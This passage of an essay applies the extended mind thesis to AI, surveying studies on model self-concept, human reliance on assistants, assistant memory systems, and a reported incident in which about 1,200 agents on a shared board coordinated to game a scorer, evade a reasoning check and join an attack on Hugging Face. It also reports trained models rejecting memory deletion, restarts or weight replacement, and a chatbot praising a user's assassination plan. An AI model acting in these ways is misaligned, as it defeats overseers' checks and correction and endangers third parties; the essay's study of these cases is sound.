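In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B-it, to identify with different things. One version of each model was trained to identify with its weights, another with the running process and its current context, and others with their model family, their goal or their stable preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs that described what the model was and when it would cease to exist, but contained no preferences or value judgements.

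Hao and Ho also trained a version on a definition taken from the extended mind thesis. The definition described the model as its weights, which were its core, together with the tools, access and memory it acts through. Under this definition, a model that lost some of its tools or memory would still exist but be "diminished", and it would end only when its weights no longer existed anywhere.

Then they asked each version whether another deployment with the same weights, memories, goals, preferences and tools was the model itself or a different individual. Before training, fewer than 1% of answers said it was the model itself. After training, the figure was 70% for versions that identified with their weights, 85% to 100% for versions with tools and memory, and 0% for versions that identified with a running process. A model's account of its own boundary is evidently easy to train, so it is poor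 evidence of where the boundary was before training.

In one scenario, the operator asks the model to approve a proposal to move its stored memories to another system, which would leave the model without them. Hao and Ho collected 64 answers from each version. The table gives the share of decisions that rejected the proposal. It leaves out gpt-oss-120b, which reached a decision in only 7 of 64 cases before training.

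| Model | Before training | Identifies with weights, tools and memory | Identifies with the running process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 100% | 36% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 10% | 10% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34% | 40% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0% | 6% | 45% |

Learning that memory was part of them did not make the models much more protective of it, and one became far less protective. Learning that they were a running process had a larger effect in three of the four. The definitions may explain this, since a model has less reason to refuse if it has learned that losing its memories would only diminish it than if it has learned that replacing the content of its context would make it a different individual. Clark and Chalmers's view of Otto is closer to the first definition, since he would survive losing his notebook but would lose some of his beliefs.

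Without any such training, the models disagreed about what mattered most. Hao and Ho asked them to choose three of six things for a second deployment to carry over, and to rank them by priority. Three of the untrained models put the current objectives first in 89% to 98% of their answers. Gemma put its stored memories and conversation history first in 86%, and gpt-oss-120b chose its tools most often, in 42%. A model could choose to keep something without regarding it as part of itself, but the results do suggest that models share no default that could be used to determine where an AI agent ends.

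The wording of a question can change the answers considerably. Among versions that identified with their model family, an average of only about 2% of answers put "the archive of earlier checkpoints" (saved older versions) first. When Hao and Ho changed this to "the current model series", which included planned successors, the average rose to 63%. The new wording described a family better, so the low first figure may reflect a poor description rather than inconsistency in how the models identified themselves. But an experimenter who had used only one wording would have drawn a wrong conclusion.

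Prompts can also change which model a system takes itself to be. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used system prompts to tell models that they were another company's model, in language similar to what the public chat services use. Two of the models were more easily convinced that they were Claude than that they were any of the others. The experiment didn't test whether a model's memory belongs to it, but if a prompt can change what a model says its name is, the model's statements about its memory are uncertain evidence too.

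The coupling conditions do not include self-description. The argument that Otto's notebook holds his beliefs rests on how he uses it, so the argument would be unaffected if he thought of it as just a notebook. Likewise, a model could describe itself as only its weights while consulting its memory store before every action and accepting whatever it found there.

A model's view of what it is may still affect which changes it accepts. The versions that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models did, and the versions that identified with a running process rejected a restart 52 points more often. The questions were hypothetical, each version was trained only once, and no model could prevent any of these changes. Even so, a developer who tells an agent that its memory store is part of it should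 check how the agent responds when someone needs to correct or delete that store.

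## Experiments on people: accepting advice and losing the assistant

Researchers can make an assistant give a person a wrong answer, or take the assistant away and see what she can still do. A model's weights stay the same during a test, but a person may learn while she uses the assistant. How well she does without it therefore depends on both how much she relied on it and what she learned while using it.

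### Planting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Participants could choose to consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong.

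Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' business school, that people who consulted it adopted its wrong answers over 80% of the time. If both rates hold for the questions the chatbot got wrong, participants adopted its answer on at least 40% of them. Accuracy fell by much less, presumably because many participants would have got those questions wrong anyway.

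An acceptance rate of 80% comes close to automatic endorsement. A consultation rate of a little over half falls well short of constancy, although participants who think a puzzle is easy may see no reason to ask. Shaw and Nave call the behaviour cognitive surrender and distinguish it from handing a defined task to a calculator. In cognitive surrender, a person stops evaluating the machine's answer and adopts it as her own. This is very nearly Clark's trust condition, but Shaw and Nave describe it as a failing. Using the chatbot also made participants more confident, even after it had misled them. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when participants were paid for correct answers and given feedback on each question.

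Feedback made a much larger difference in the four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still relied on it. The analysis of the first experiment covered 123 students.

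When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21%. Without feedback, the good-record model persuaded them 38% of the time and the bad-record model 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the record made no difference there. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, rather than building gradually as a model proved reliable.

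The two sets of experiments probably found different effects of feedback because the errors were distributed differently. After a few corrections, people can recognize an adviser that is always wrong. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right on some questions and wrong on others, so learning that it had just made a mistake didn't help much with the next puzzle. Real models are more like their chatbot. Otto discovers the error when he arrives at 51st Street and finds no museum, but someone who asks a model about the causes of a war may never find out that the answer was wrong.

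A model that argues for five minutes is also a poor stand-in for a notebook, because the trust condition is about accepting information without scrutiny. A participant who listens to an argument and changes her mind has scrutinised the claim, however badly. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced some of the conversations with a single line stating the model's answer, which is closer to what Otto reads in his notebook. These bare hints were substantially less persuasive, so part of what looks like automatic endorsement in the conversations must be persuasion. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, so that persuasion wasn't all good argument.

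### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that people fail to check advice, because they may check every answer but be bad at spotting mistakes. It helps to compare how often they accept right advice with how often they accept wrong advice. If they never check, the two rates will be the same, and the better their checking works, the further apart the rates will be.

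In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials and wrong in the rest. Participants rejected its advice in 30.5% of all trials (20.8% in which it was right and 9.7% in which it was wrong). They therefore followed 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice, a difference of 11 points. Participants did not accept everything automatically, but they were only slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to reject.

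Giving participants a richer display of the advice did not help them choose. They agreed with the AI more often, and the pattern was almost exactly what one would expect if they had simply become more agreeable across the board. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with similar results for explanations, which can make people accept more of both the right and the wrong recommendations. Some other measures worked better:

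- Showing sources helped people reject a model's wrong answers.
- Expressions of doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", lowered reliance on the answers.
- Making people deliberate reduced their overreliance, although they liked those systems less.
- Making verification more worthwhile also reduced overreliance.

Forcing users to deliberate is incompatible with the trust condition, but an assistant can express doubt and still meet it, since people also rely less on their own memories when those feel vague.

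Jones and colleagues found that models arguing for the truth did better than models arguing for a falsehood only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. People who score high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, were also best at resisting persuasion. Confidence and enjoyment of thinking are not expertise, and confident people can be wrong, so these results don't establish that people who know a subject are harder to mislead.

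### The pair against the better of the two

Margondai and colleagues claim that a person and an AI together often do worse than whichever of them is better alone. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. Most of the experiments predate current language models, and many used simple classifiers. The results also varied enormously. I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, was 97.7%. An average over such results can't predict how a particular person will do with a particular model.

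The figures from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* show how a pair can fall short. If rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer, as the paper's own measure of team accuracy implies, then

accuracy of the pair = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is how often the AI is right, a is the share of correct advice that the person accepts, and r is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. With p = 0.75, a = 0.723 and r = 0.388, the pair is right 64% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone. To do better than the AI without accepting more of its correct advice, participants would have had to reject more than 83% of its wrong advice.

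A participant who accepted everything would have scored 75%, higher than the people who used their judgement. This is a problem for the advice to check a model's output, which was one side of the endorsement dilemma. Checking helps only if people catch enough errors to make up for the good answers they reject, and these participants rejected more than two good answers for every bad one.

These results don't show whether the pair is one system. A tennis player who thinks about her stroke may play worse than she would on instinct, but both the thinking and the instinct are hers. The comparison makes no sense for Otto, because his notebook can't go to the museum without him. It is still useful for deciding whether a person and a model should share a task.

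### Taking the assistant away

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to PsyPost, the trial ran in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four ninety-minute sessions. One group used a version similar to ordinary ChatGPT, and another used a tutor version with prompts designed to protect learning by giving hints instead of solutions. During practice, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary version and 127% higher with the tutor than in a control group without AI. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse than the control group. The tutor's safeguards prevented most of this harm.

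*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports shorter experiments with a newer model. Adults recruited online worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had the solution to each problem, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and they had to solve three more problems alone. In the table, the effect size d is the difference between the two groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

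| Task | Participants analysed | Solved alone, after using GPT-5 | Solved alone, control group | Effect size d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) |

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but in the AI group a person who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying. The second experiment used a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the effect shrank by more than half. I would therefore give the second result more weight.

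Participants could also skip a problem. In the first experiment, those who had lost GPT-5 skipped 20% of the final problems and the control group skipped 11%. In the reading experiment, the figures were 8% and 1%. In the second experiment, the difference was smaller, 10% against 7%, and may be due to chance.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete code for both tasks if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The assisted group did not finish the tasks significantly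 faster.

How people used the assistant seems to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the assisted programmers into six patterns of use. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, close to the control group. The four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24% and were the slowest. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they had asked GPT-5 mainly for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%. But the participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

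In other experiments, people did better afterwards. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a 2026 trial, found that a single study session raised the test scores of students without AI by about one standard deviation, and that access to AI added roughly another quarter of that gain. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules of the first test, which makes the size of the immediate gain less certain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial in which 968 participants practised empathic communication while an AI judged and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures.

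The best-known study in this area is weaker than most of these. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab published a preprint, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, about 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG). According to *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and the lowest sense of owning their essays, and some effects lingered when they later wrote unaided. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the small sample, the EEG methods, inconsistencies in the reported results and limited transparency about the procedure, and doubt that others could reproduce the analyses.

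Even if the brain recordings are reliable, they aren't evidence for or against the extended mind. A person who has a model write her sentences will probably do less of that work in her brain. Defenders of the extended mind would say that part of the process had moved outside her brain, while defenders of the embedded view would say that she was thinking less.

### Lost parts and skills that never formed

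If someone takes Otto's notebook away, he can't find the museum, and on Clark and Chalmers's view he has lost part of his mind. The programmers who did badly on the Trio quiz don't seem to have lost anything, because they had never known the library and got through the tasks with the assistant's help without learning it.

Fan's notation makes the difference easier to see. K₀ is what a person can do alone before she starts using the assistant, Y is what she produces with it, and K₁ is what she can do alone afterwards. A control group that practises without the assistant has its own K₁. Two quantities then describe what happens when the assistant goes:

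- drop on removal = Y − K₁
- learning forgone = K₁ of the control group − K₁ of the assisted group

The drop in performance when the assistant is removed is the kind of loss Otto would suffer without his notebook. He has no forgone learning, because a man with the same disease and no notebook wouldn't have remembered the address either. Bastani and colleagues' 17%, Liu and colleagues' figures and the Trio quiz results all come from comparisons with a control group, so they measure forgone learning. The results that have caused the most concern about AI and thinking therefore do not measure what a person loses when part of an extended system disappears.

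The following scores out of 100 are invented. They show why a study needs a test before use as well as a control group.

| Person | Alone, before (K₀) | With assistant (Y) | Alone, after (K₁) | Control group, after | Drop on removal | Learning forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who stays in practice | 80 | 95 | 80 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| Expert who gets out of practice | 80 | 95 | 70 | 80 | 25 | 10 |
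| Beginner who asks for answers | 40 | 85 | 42 | 60 | 43 | 18 |
| Beginner who asks for explanations | 40 | 75 | 62 | 60 | 13 | −2 |

The second expert and the first beginner both end up performing worse than their control groups. Only the test taken before they used the assistant distinguishes the expert, who lost a skill, from the beginner, who never acquired one. The expert who stays in practice is the purest case of Otto's kind of loss, because she can do more with the assistant than without it, and using it has not reduced what she can do on her own.

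Liu and colleagues' second experiment had all of these elements, and it suggests that using an assistant may also make people less willing to work without one. Participants who had asked for direct answers ended up 11 percentage points below their own pretest, while the control group ended up 1 point above. Being out of practice is an unlikely explanation, because adults don't forget how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. The pretest contained only easy problems, which makes the two scores hard to compare. These participants also skipped more of the problems, so they may still have had the skill but been less willing to use it. Liu and colleagues suggest that people find unaided work more tiresome after getting answers in seconds. A second test a few days later would help distinguish lost motivation from a skill that never formed, since only the motivation might return without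 any teaching.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 study of logic puzzles, also tested people before, during and after a phase in which they could get AI help, and it varied the price of that help at random. In the last phase, participants who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, while the others solved 3.86. That difference may only show that weaker solvers ask for more help. Comparing people who faced different prices is fairer, because the price affects how much help they buy but doesn't depend on their ability.

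A large drop in performance when the assistant is taken away still doesn't show that it was part of anyone's mind, just as deleting an agent's memory store didn't show that the store was part of the agent. After removing the assistant, researchers could give some people their own assistant back and others an equally capable one without their files and past conversations. This would at least separate Otto's relation to his notebook from dependence on a service, since somebody else's notebook would be useless to Otto. If the programmer at the shop works just as well with any good coding model, her loss was more like losing electricity or a taxi service. If only her own assistant restores her performance, she lost something fitted to her.

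### Mistaking the assistant's work for one's own

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* reports a 2026 experiment in which 29 students programmed with AI and 26 without. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of code from their own submission, compared with 85% of those without. At a later test, 41% of the AI group could recall no line at all, compared with 4% of the others. The students without AI spent 11.4 minutes on one of the tasks, while the AI group spent 5.9, so some of the difference may come from time spent looking at the code. Margondai and colleagues report that in the MIT study, 83% of the people who used a language model couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

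These are failures of memory, which don't yet amount to confusion about who wrote what. The programming students who used AI also felt less ownership of their work, as did the essay writers in the MIT study. If anything, someone who says an essay doesn't feel like hers is aware of where it came from.

Using chatbots may make people worse at judging what they know. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil found that searching the internet led people to overrate their own knowledge, and *Doom Researching* suggests that chatbots could strengthen this effect because they produce fluent prose that resembles a person's own reasoning. Shaw and Nave found that a chatbot raised people's confidence even when its answers were wrong, which is consistent with this. A student can know that ChatGPT wrote a summary and still wrongly think she could explain the subject without help.

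Whether that student is making a mistake depends partly on the dispute about extension. If what she can reliably look up is part of what she believes, she is right to count it as something she knows, and is mistaken only about where the knowledge is. Otto could truthfully say that he knew where the museum was, but not that he could get there without his notebook. Researchers who want to measure overconfidence should therefore ask people what they could do without the assistant, and then test them without it.

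To test source confusion directly, researchers could show a writer individual sentences some time after she had finished a text with a model, and ask her which were hers. Some would be hers, some the model's and some new. If she claimed 8 of the model's 20 sentences (40%) and 2 of 20 new ones (10%), the difference of 30 percentage points would be confusion beyond guessing. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the feeling of authorship as a sign of where a person's thinking ends, and such a result would undermine that use. It wouldn't count for or against extension on Clark and Chalmers's account, which doesn't require Otto to forget that he is reading a notebook.

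### Sessions of an hour and habits of a year

These experiments provide less evidence about constancy than about the other conditions. Liu and colleagues' participants used GPT-5 for ten to fifteen minutes, the programmers had at most 35 minutes with their assistant, and even Bastani and colleagues' students had only four sessions. The researchers decided when the assistant was available and usually encouraged people to use it. Otto's reliance on his notebook is a habit built up over years, and researchers can't observe such a habit by giving someone a tool for the first time.

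The same goes for trust. A participant who accepts an unfamiliar chatbot's answer may tend to believe computers in general, or may not care much about a puzzle that has no consequences for her. Someone who has used the same assistant every day for a year has had time to learn where it fails. She may be more guarded than the participants in these experiments, or she may have stopped checking altogether. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on how often she discovers the assistant's mistakes.

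A few experiments follow people for longer, but mostly after they have stopped using AI. Fan reports one by André Barcaui in which 120 students studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional means, and took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored eleven percentage points lower. This shows that a deficit can last for weeks, but the experiment did not measure the effect of weeks of steady use. None of the studies of general-purpose assistants that Fan reviews links individuals' records of use to their later unaided ability on any meaningful scale.

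A better study would give randomly chosen participants an assistant for six months and log each time it was relevant and whether they consulted it. The assistant would be unavailable on a few unannounced days. Researchers would test all participants without it at the start, at the end and some weeks later. This would directly measure constancy, meaning how consistently people consult the assistant when it is relevant. It would also distinguish the drop in performance when the assistant is removed from the learning people missed while using it. Workplace records cover longer periods but lack random assignment.

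The hard part would be keeping the control group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers made the ban stricter for the second pilot, and about a quarter still broke it. This doesn't prove that participants used AI out of habit, because the main study paid a flat fee, and if the pilots did too, participants could earn more per hour by finishing quickly. But a six-month trial would have to maintain the ban for far longer than a single session.

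## Observations of systems in use, case reports and surveys

ChatGPT has had a memory feature since April 2024, so some people have relied on it for far longer than any of the experiments lasted. But there is usually no comparison group in ordinary use, so when something changes it is hard to tell why.

### Who writes an assistant's memory

Otto writes his notebook, corrects it and decides when to open it. In current assistants these jobs fall to different parties.

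Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has two kinds of memory. The programmer writes a file of instructions, and the agent writes notes, for example about the programmer's corrections. According to Anthropic, the software loads the instruction file at the start of every session. It loads only the first 200 lines of an index to the agent's notes, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is less, and the model has to request the notes themselves. If the index grows to 260 lines, the software does not load the last 60 in the next session, although they are still on the disk.

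The agents in GitHub Copilot, another programming assistant, write memories about a repository, the store of code for one project. GitHub (2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews code and notices that a version number has to match in three files. It saves this fact with references to the lines that support it, and an agent that later writes code for the same project gets the memory in its prompt. When GitHub (2026) opened the feature to all paid plans, it announced that memories expire after 28 days, but an agent that finds one still correct and useful can save it again. Users first had to switch the feature on, but it has been on by default for two of the individual plans since March, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

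At first, ChatGPT saved a note mainly when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, introduced in 2025 and since rebuilt, that uses past chats to write and revise memories without being asked. Anthropic's Claude app saves topics during the conversation, and the user can open, edit or delete each one, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The owner of a company account cannot read an employee's entries but can turn memory off for everyone, which deletes all entries.

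| Memory | Who writes it | Who can change or delete it | When the model gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, instruction file | Mainly the user or her team | The user or her team | At the start of every session |
| Claude Code, agent's notes | The agent | The user and the agent | Index at the start, notes on request |
| GitHub Copilot | Copilot's agents | Agents can save corrections, and entries expire after 28 days | Most recent entries at the start |
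| ChatGPT | A background process, or the model when the user asks | The user, partly through a summary | When the system finds it relevant |
| Claude app | The model, sometimes at the user's request | The user, and a company's owner can delete everything | In new conversations |

The instruction file in Claude Code comes closest to constancy, because the software loads it automatically. Anthropic warns that the model may still not follow the instructions strictly, that long files lower compliance, and that the model may pick arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. Otto could also open his notebook at the right page and fail to take in what is written there, but we would not expect that to happen often.

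According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when earlier context is likely to improve the answer. This is compatible with constancy, which concerns only the occasions when the resource is relevant. But the software determines relevance, and a user who has forgotten what she said in March can't tell when it has missed something. A feature list doesn't show how often the system finds a relevant memory when one exists, so OpenAI would have to publish that rate for us to assess constancy.

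Whether a stored item meets the past-endorsement criterion depends on whose memory it is supposed to be. If it is the programmer's, her instruction file passes because she chose what to write in it, but ChatGPT's background memories often fail. In OpenAI's example, the system stores that a user is going to Singapore in July and later changes this to say that she went. If she cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, the system now holds a false statement about her life that she never accepted. She may not find it, because the summary she can inspect leaves out some details. She can ask ChatGPT not to mention something again, but this doesn't delete the chat it came from.

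If the agent is the one whose mind is extended, its own notes are a better candidate for part of that mind than the user's instructions, provided the same agent wrote and reads them. In Claude Code, a sub-agent does not get the main conversation's notes, though developers can give it a separate folder for its own. Only a fork, a copy that inherits the whole conversation so far, starts with the main conversation's notes.

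GitHub deliberately designed its memory system not to meet the condition of automatic endorsement. It prompts each agent to check the cited lines of code before applying a memory, and to save a corrected version if the code contradicts it. When GitHub planted false memories with misleading references, its agents found the contradictions in every test case. Checking makes sense because other people keep changing the code that a memory describes, while the museum address in Otto's notebook seldom changes.

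GitHub also ran one of the few controlled comparisons in real use. In randomised tests, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83% when it did not. With memories, positive feedback on code reviews rose only from 75% to 77%. These are the company's own figures, and like the removal experiments, they show only that the memory is useful.

### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

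GitHub built the store that Copilot's agents share, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents built one themselves. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each with its own task and supposedly no contact with the others. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

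Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They shared this goal and divided the work. One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that began with PHASEONE[big]. It never had sole command, and its share fell from about 20% of assignments on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July as other coordinators became active.

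The agents also relied on each other's findings. On 11 July one agent reported a discovery, a second reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds dropped what they were doing to build on it without each checking it first. A mistaken belief spread in the same way. The agents expected the scorer to read the record of how they had reached their answers, and much of their joint work went into getting round this check, which OpenAI had never switched on. If each agent had relied only on its own reading of the test, some might have tried a simpler approach and learned that the check was off.

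For an individual agent, the board could work rather like Otto's notebook. METR notes that resetting an agent's working environment would also return its memory to an earlier state, but the messages it had written would remain on the board. The agent could then read the board to find out what it had done before the reset.

Several facts count against calling the 1,200 agents a single agent. They had different tasks and prospects. Some had already seen an answer that they thought would disqualify them, while others avoided looking at it to protect their chances. When agents needed volunteers for experiments that would probably make the volunteer fail its own task, recruiters tried to persuade candidates. One recruiter pointed out that the candidate had no score left to lose, an appeal that makes sense only if the two had separate stakes. The agents adopted commands such as HOLD, VETO and STOP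 to keep out of each other's way, but some cooperation still broke down into conflict.

The agents ran on more than one model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary of the findings that most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model and roughly 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started never took part in the board, so sharing a model was not enough to bring agents in.

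Agents running near-identical jobs still treated each other as separate. The agent that founded the board later met a newcomer with the same task. The newcomer chose a distinguishing name, and the founder gave it a file of its own research. The handover suggests they were separate, because the newcomer could not use the founder's results until it received them. The choice of name is weaker evidence, since the experiments by Hao and Ho showed that a model's description of itself is not a reliable guide to its boundaries.

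The case for a group agent is stronger. The volunteers' experiments produced information that no agent could have gathered alone, because a volunteer's own run might end before it learned the result. If the group had an aim of its own, we would expect members to give up their own goals for it. But the recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and an agent that is about to fail anyway gives up little by helping the others.

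It is also unclear whether the group ever decided anything. The agents seem to have joined the attack one at a time and for different reasons, even though over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began took part. Greenblatt lists learning how the scorer worked as the most common reason, followed by others such as finding answers to a particular task and getting shared equipment or credentials. In a gold rush, thousands of people can likewise head for the same river after one report, trade maps and agree on rules about claims without a group agent having decided to go there.

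The comparison to a gold rush understates how organised the agents were, because no one hands out assignments in a gold rush. They are probably best described as many agents, some of which formed teams for a few days. A team with a coordinator, a division of labour and a joint aim may have been a group agent for that time. On 12 July a large share of the agents' runs ended, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified in the attack, and activity fell sharply. A lack of useful results also contributed to the fall, so we can't tell how well the remaining agents would have carried on without their coordinators.

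METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI systems to sort them, so the percentages are estimates. The investigators also studied only agents that had joined the board, so the 90% figure describes agents that had already spent hours cooperating. It does not show how agents that had just arrived, or that had read the board and left, would have behaved.

### Doctors before and after AI

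Colonoscopy is a good place to study how daily use of AI affects doctors' skill over time, because clinics already record the results. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as she works. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those the doctors did without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of detection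 were still about 31% lower.

Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the result has several possible explanations. The most obvious is that the doctors had come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it. The review lists three others: a trend already under way, a seasonal effect and a change in the mix of patients. The AI itself could have led to that change in mix. If doctors preferred to use it with high-risk patients, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find.

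A rough calculation shows how large that change would have to be. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of the rest (invented figures), and that their skill did not change. Then high-risk patients would have had to fall from 42% of the unassisted examinations to 12%:

0.42 × 40% + 0.58 × 20% = 28.4%

0.12 × 40% + 0.88 × 20% = 22.4%

A shift large enough to account for the whole drop seems unlikely, especially after the adjustment, but a smaller one could account for part of it. There were also only 19 doctors, so a few of them could have changed the average a lot.

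Unlike most of the classroom results, the drop, if real, occurred in people who already had the skill. The study doesn't show whether they had lost the ability to recognise adenomas or had only become less attentive, which a few weeks of work without AI might correct. It also included no beginners, whereas Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) recruited doctors with different levels of experience for *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

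The detection rates would be the same whether part of a doctor's skill had moved into the software or she was just out of practice.

### Delusions built up with a chatbot

Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, examines what happens when a person's thinking with a chatbot goes wrong. She draws on distributed cognition, a family of theories in which thinking can be spread across people and things to varying degrees.

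Osler's first case is LLM-Otto, who asks a chatbot with memory to remind him of his favourite places in New York. One day the chatbot's list includes the "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist, and he wanders round Manhattan looking for it. Osler holds that the error occurs in the process of remembering that he and the chatbot carry out together, so he has misremembered rather than received false information from outside.

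Her second case is real. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail spent weeks talking to "Sarai", a Replika companion chatbot, about killing Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a Sith assassin from *Star Wars*. Sarai told him that it was impressed, that his plan was wise and that he was well trained. On Christmas Day police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a loaded crossbow.

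Here the false belief came from the user, and the chatbot kept it going. Osler thinks that Sarai was both a tool with which Chail stored and developed his plans, as he might have used a diary, and something like another person who agreed with him. When someone else seems to see the world as we do, we have a reason to think it is real, and Osler argues that a chatbot can supply this reassurance even to people who know that it is not a person. A friend might have been alarmed or asked questions, but Sarai offered no resistance.

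The competing reading is the ordinary clinical one, in which the delusion was a symptom of Chail's illness. Psychiatrists who assessed him after his arrest found that he was suffering from psychosis, with delusional ideas, auditory hallucinations and depression. On this reading, the chatbot encouraged the delusion and may have made it more dangerous, but Chail was the one who had it. Psychiatrists have long known of delusions shared by two people, called *folie à deux*, and they regard the pair as two people even when one would probably have stayed well without the other.

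The clinical reading explains the voices, which a text conversation would not normally produce, and fits the definition of a delusion as a false belief that persists despite clear evidence against it. LLM-Otto would presumably stop believing in the Yankee Museum once he learned that nobody had heard of it, which would make him mistaken rather than deluded. Osler acknowledges that she uses "delusion" more broadly than clinicians do.

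Osler's reading also has an advantage, because a diagnosis doesn't explain how a vague idea became a workable plan over several weeks. To explain that, we have to follow the conversation turn by turn. Sarai also meets one of the coupling conditions better than most chatbots, since Chail had first told her much of what she affirmed. In this respect he was reading back his own entries, as Otto does. He was less like Otto when he asked her whether she still loved him now that she knew he was an assassin, since people don't ask notebooks such questions.

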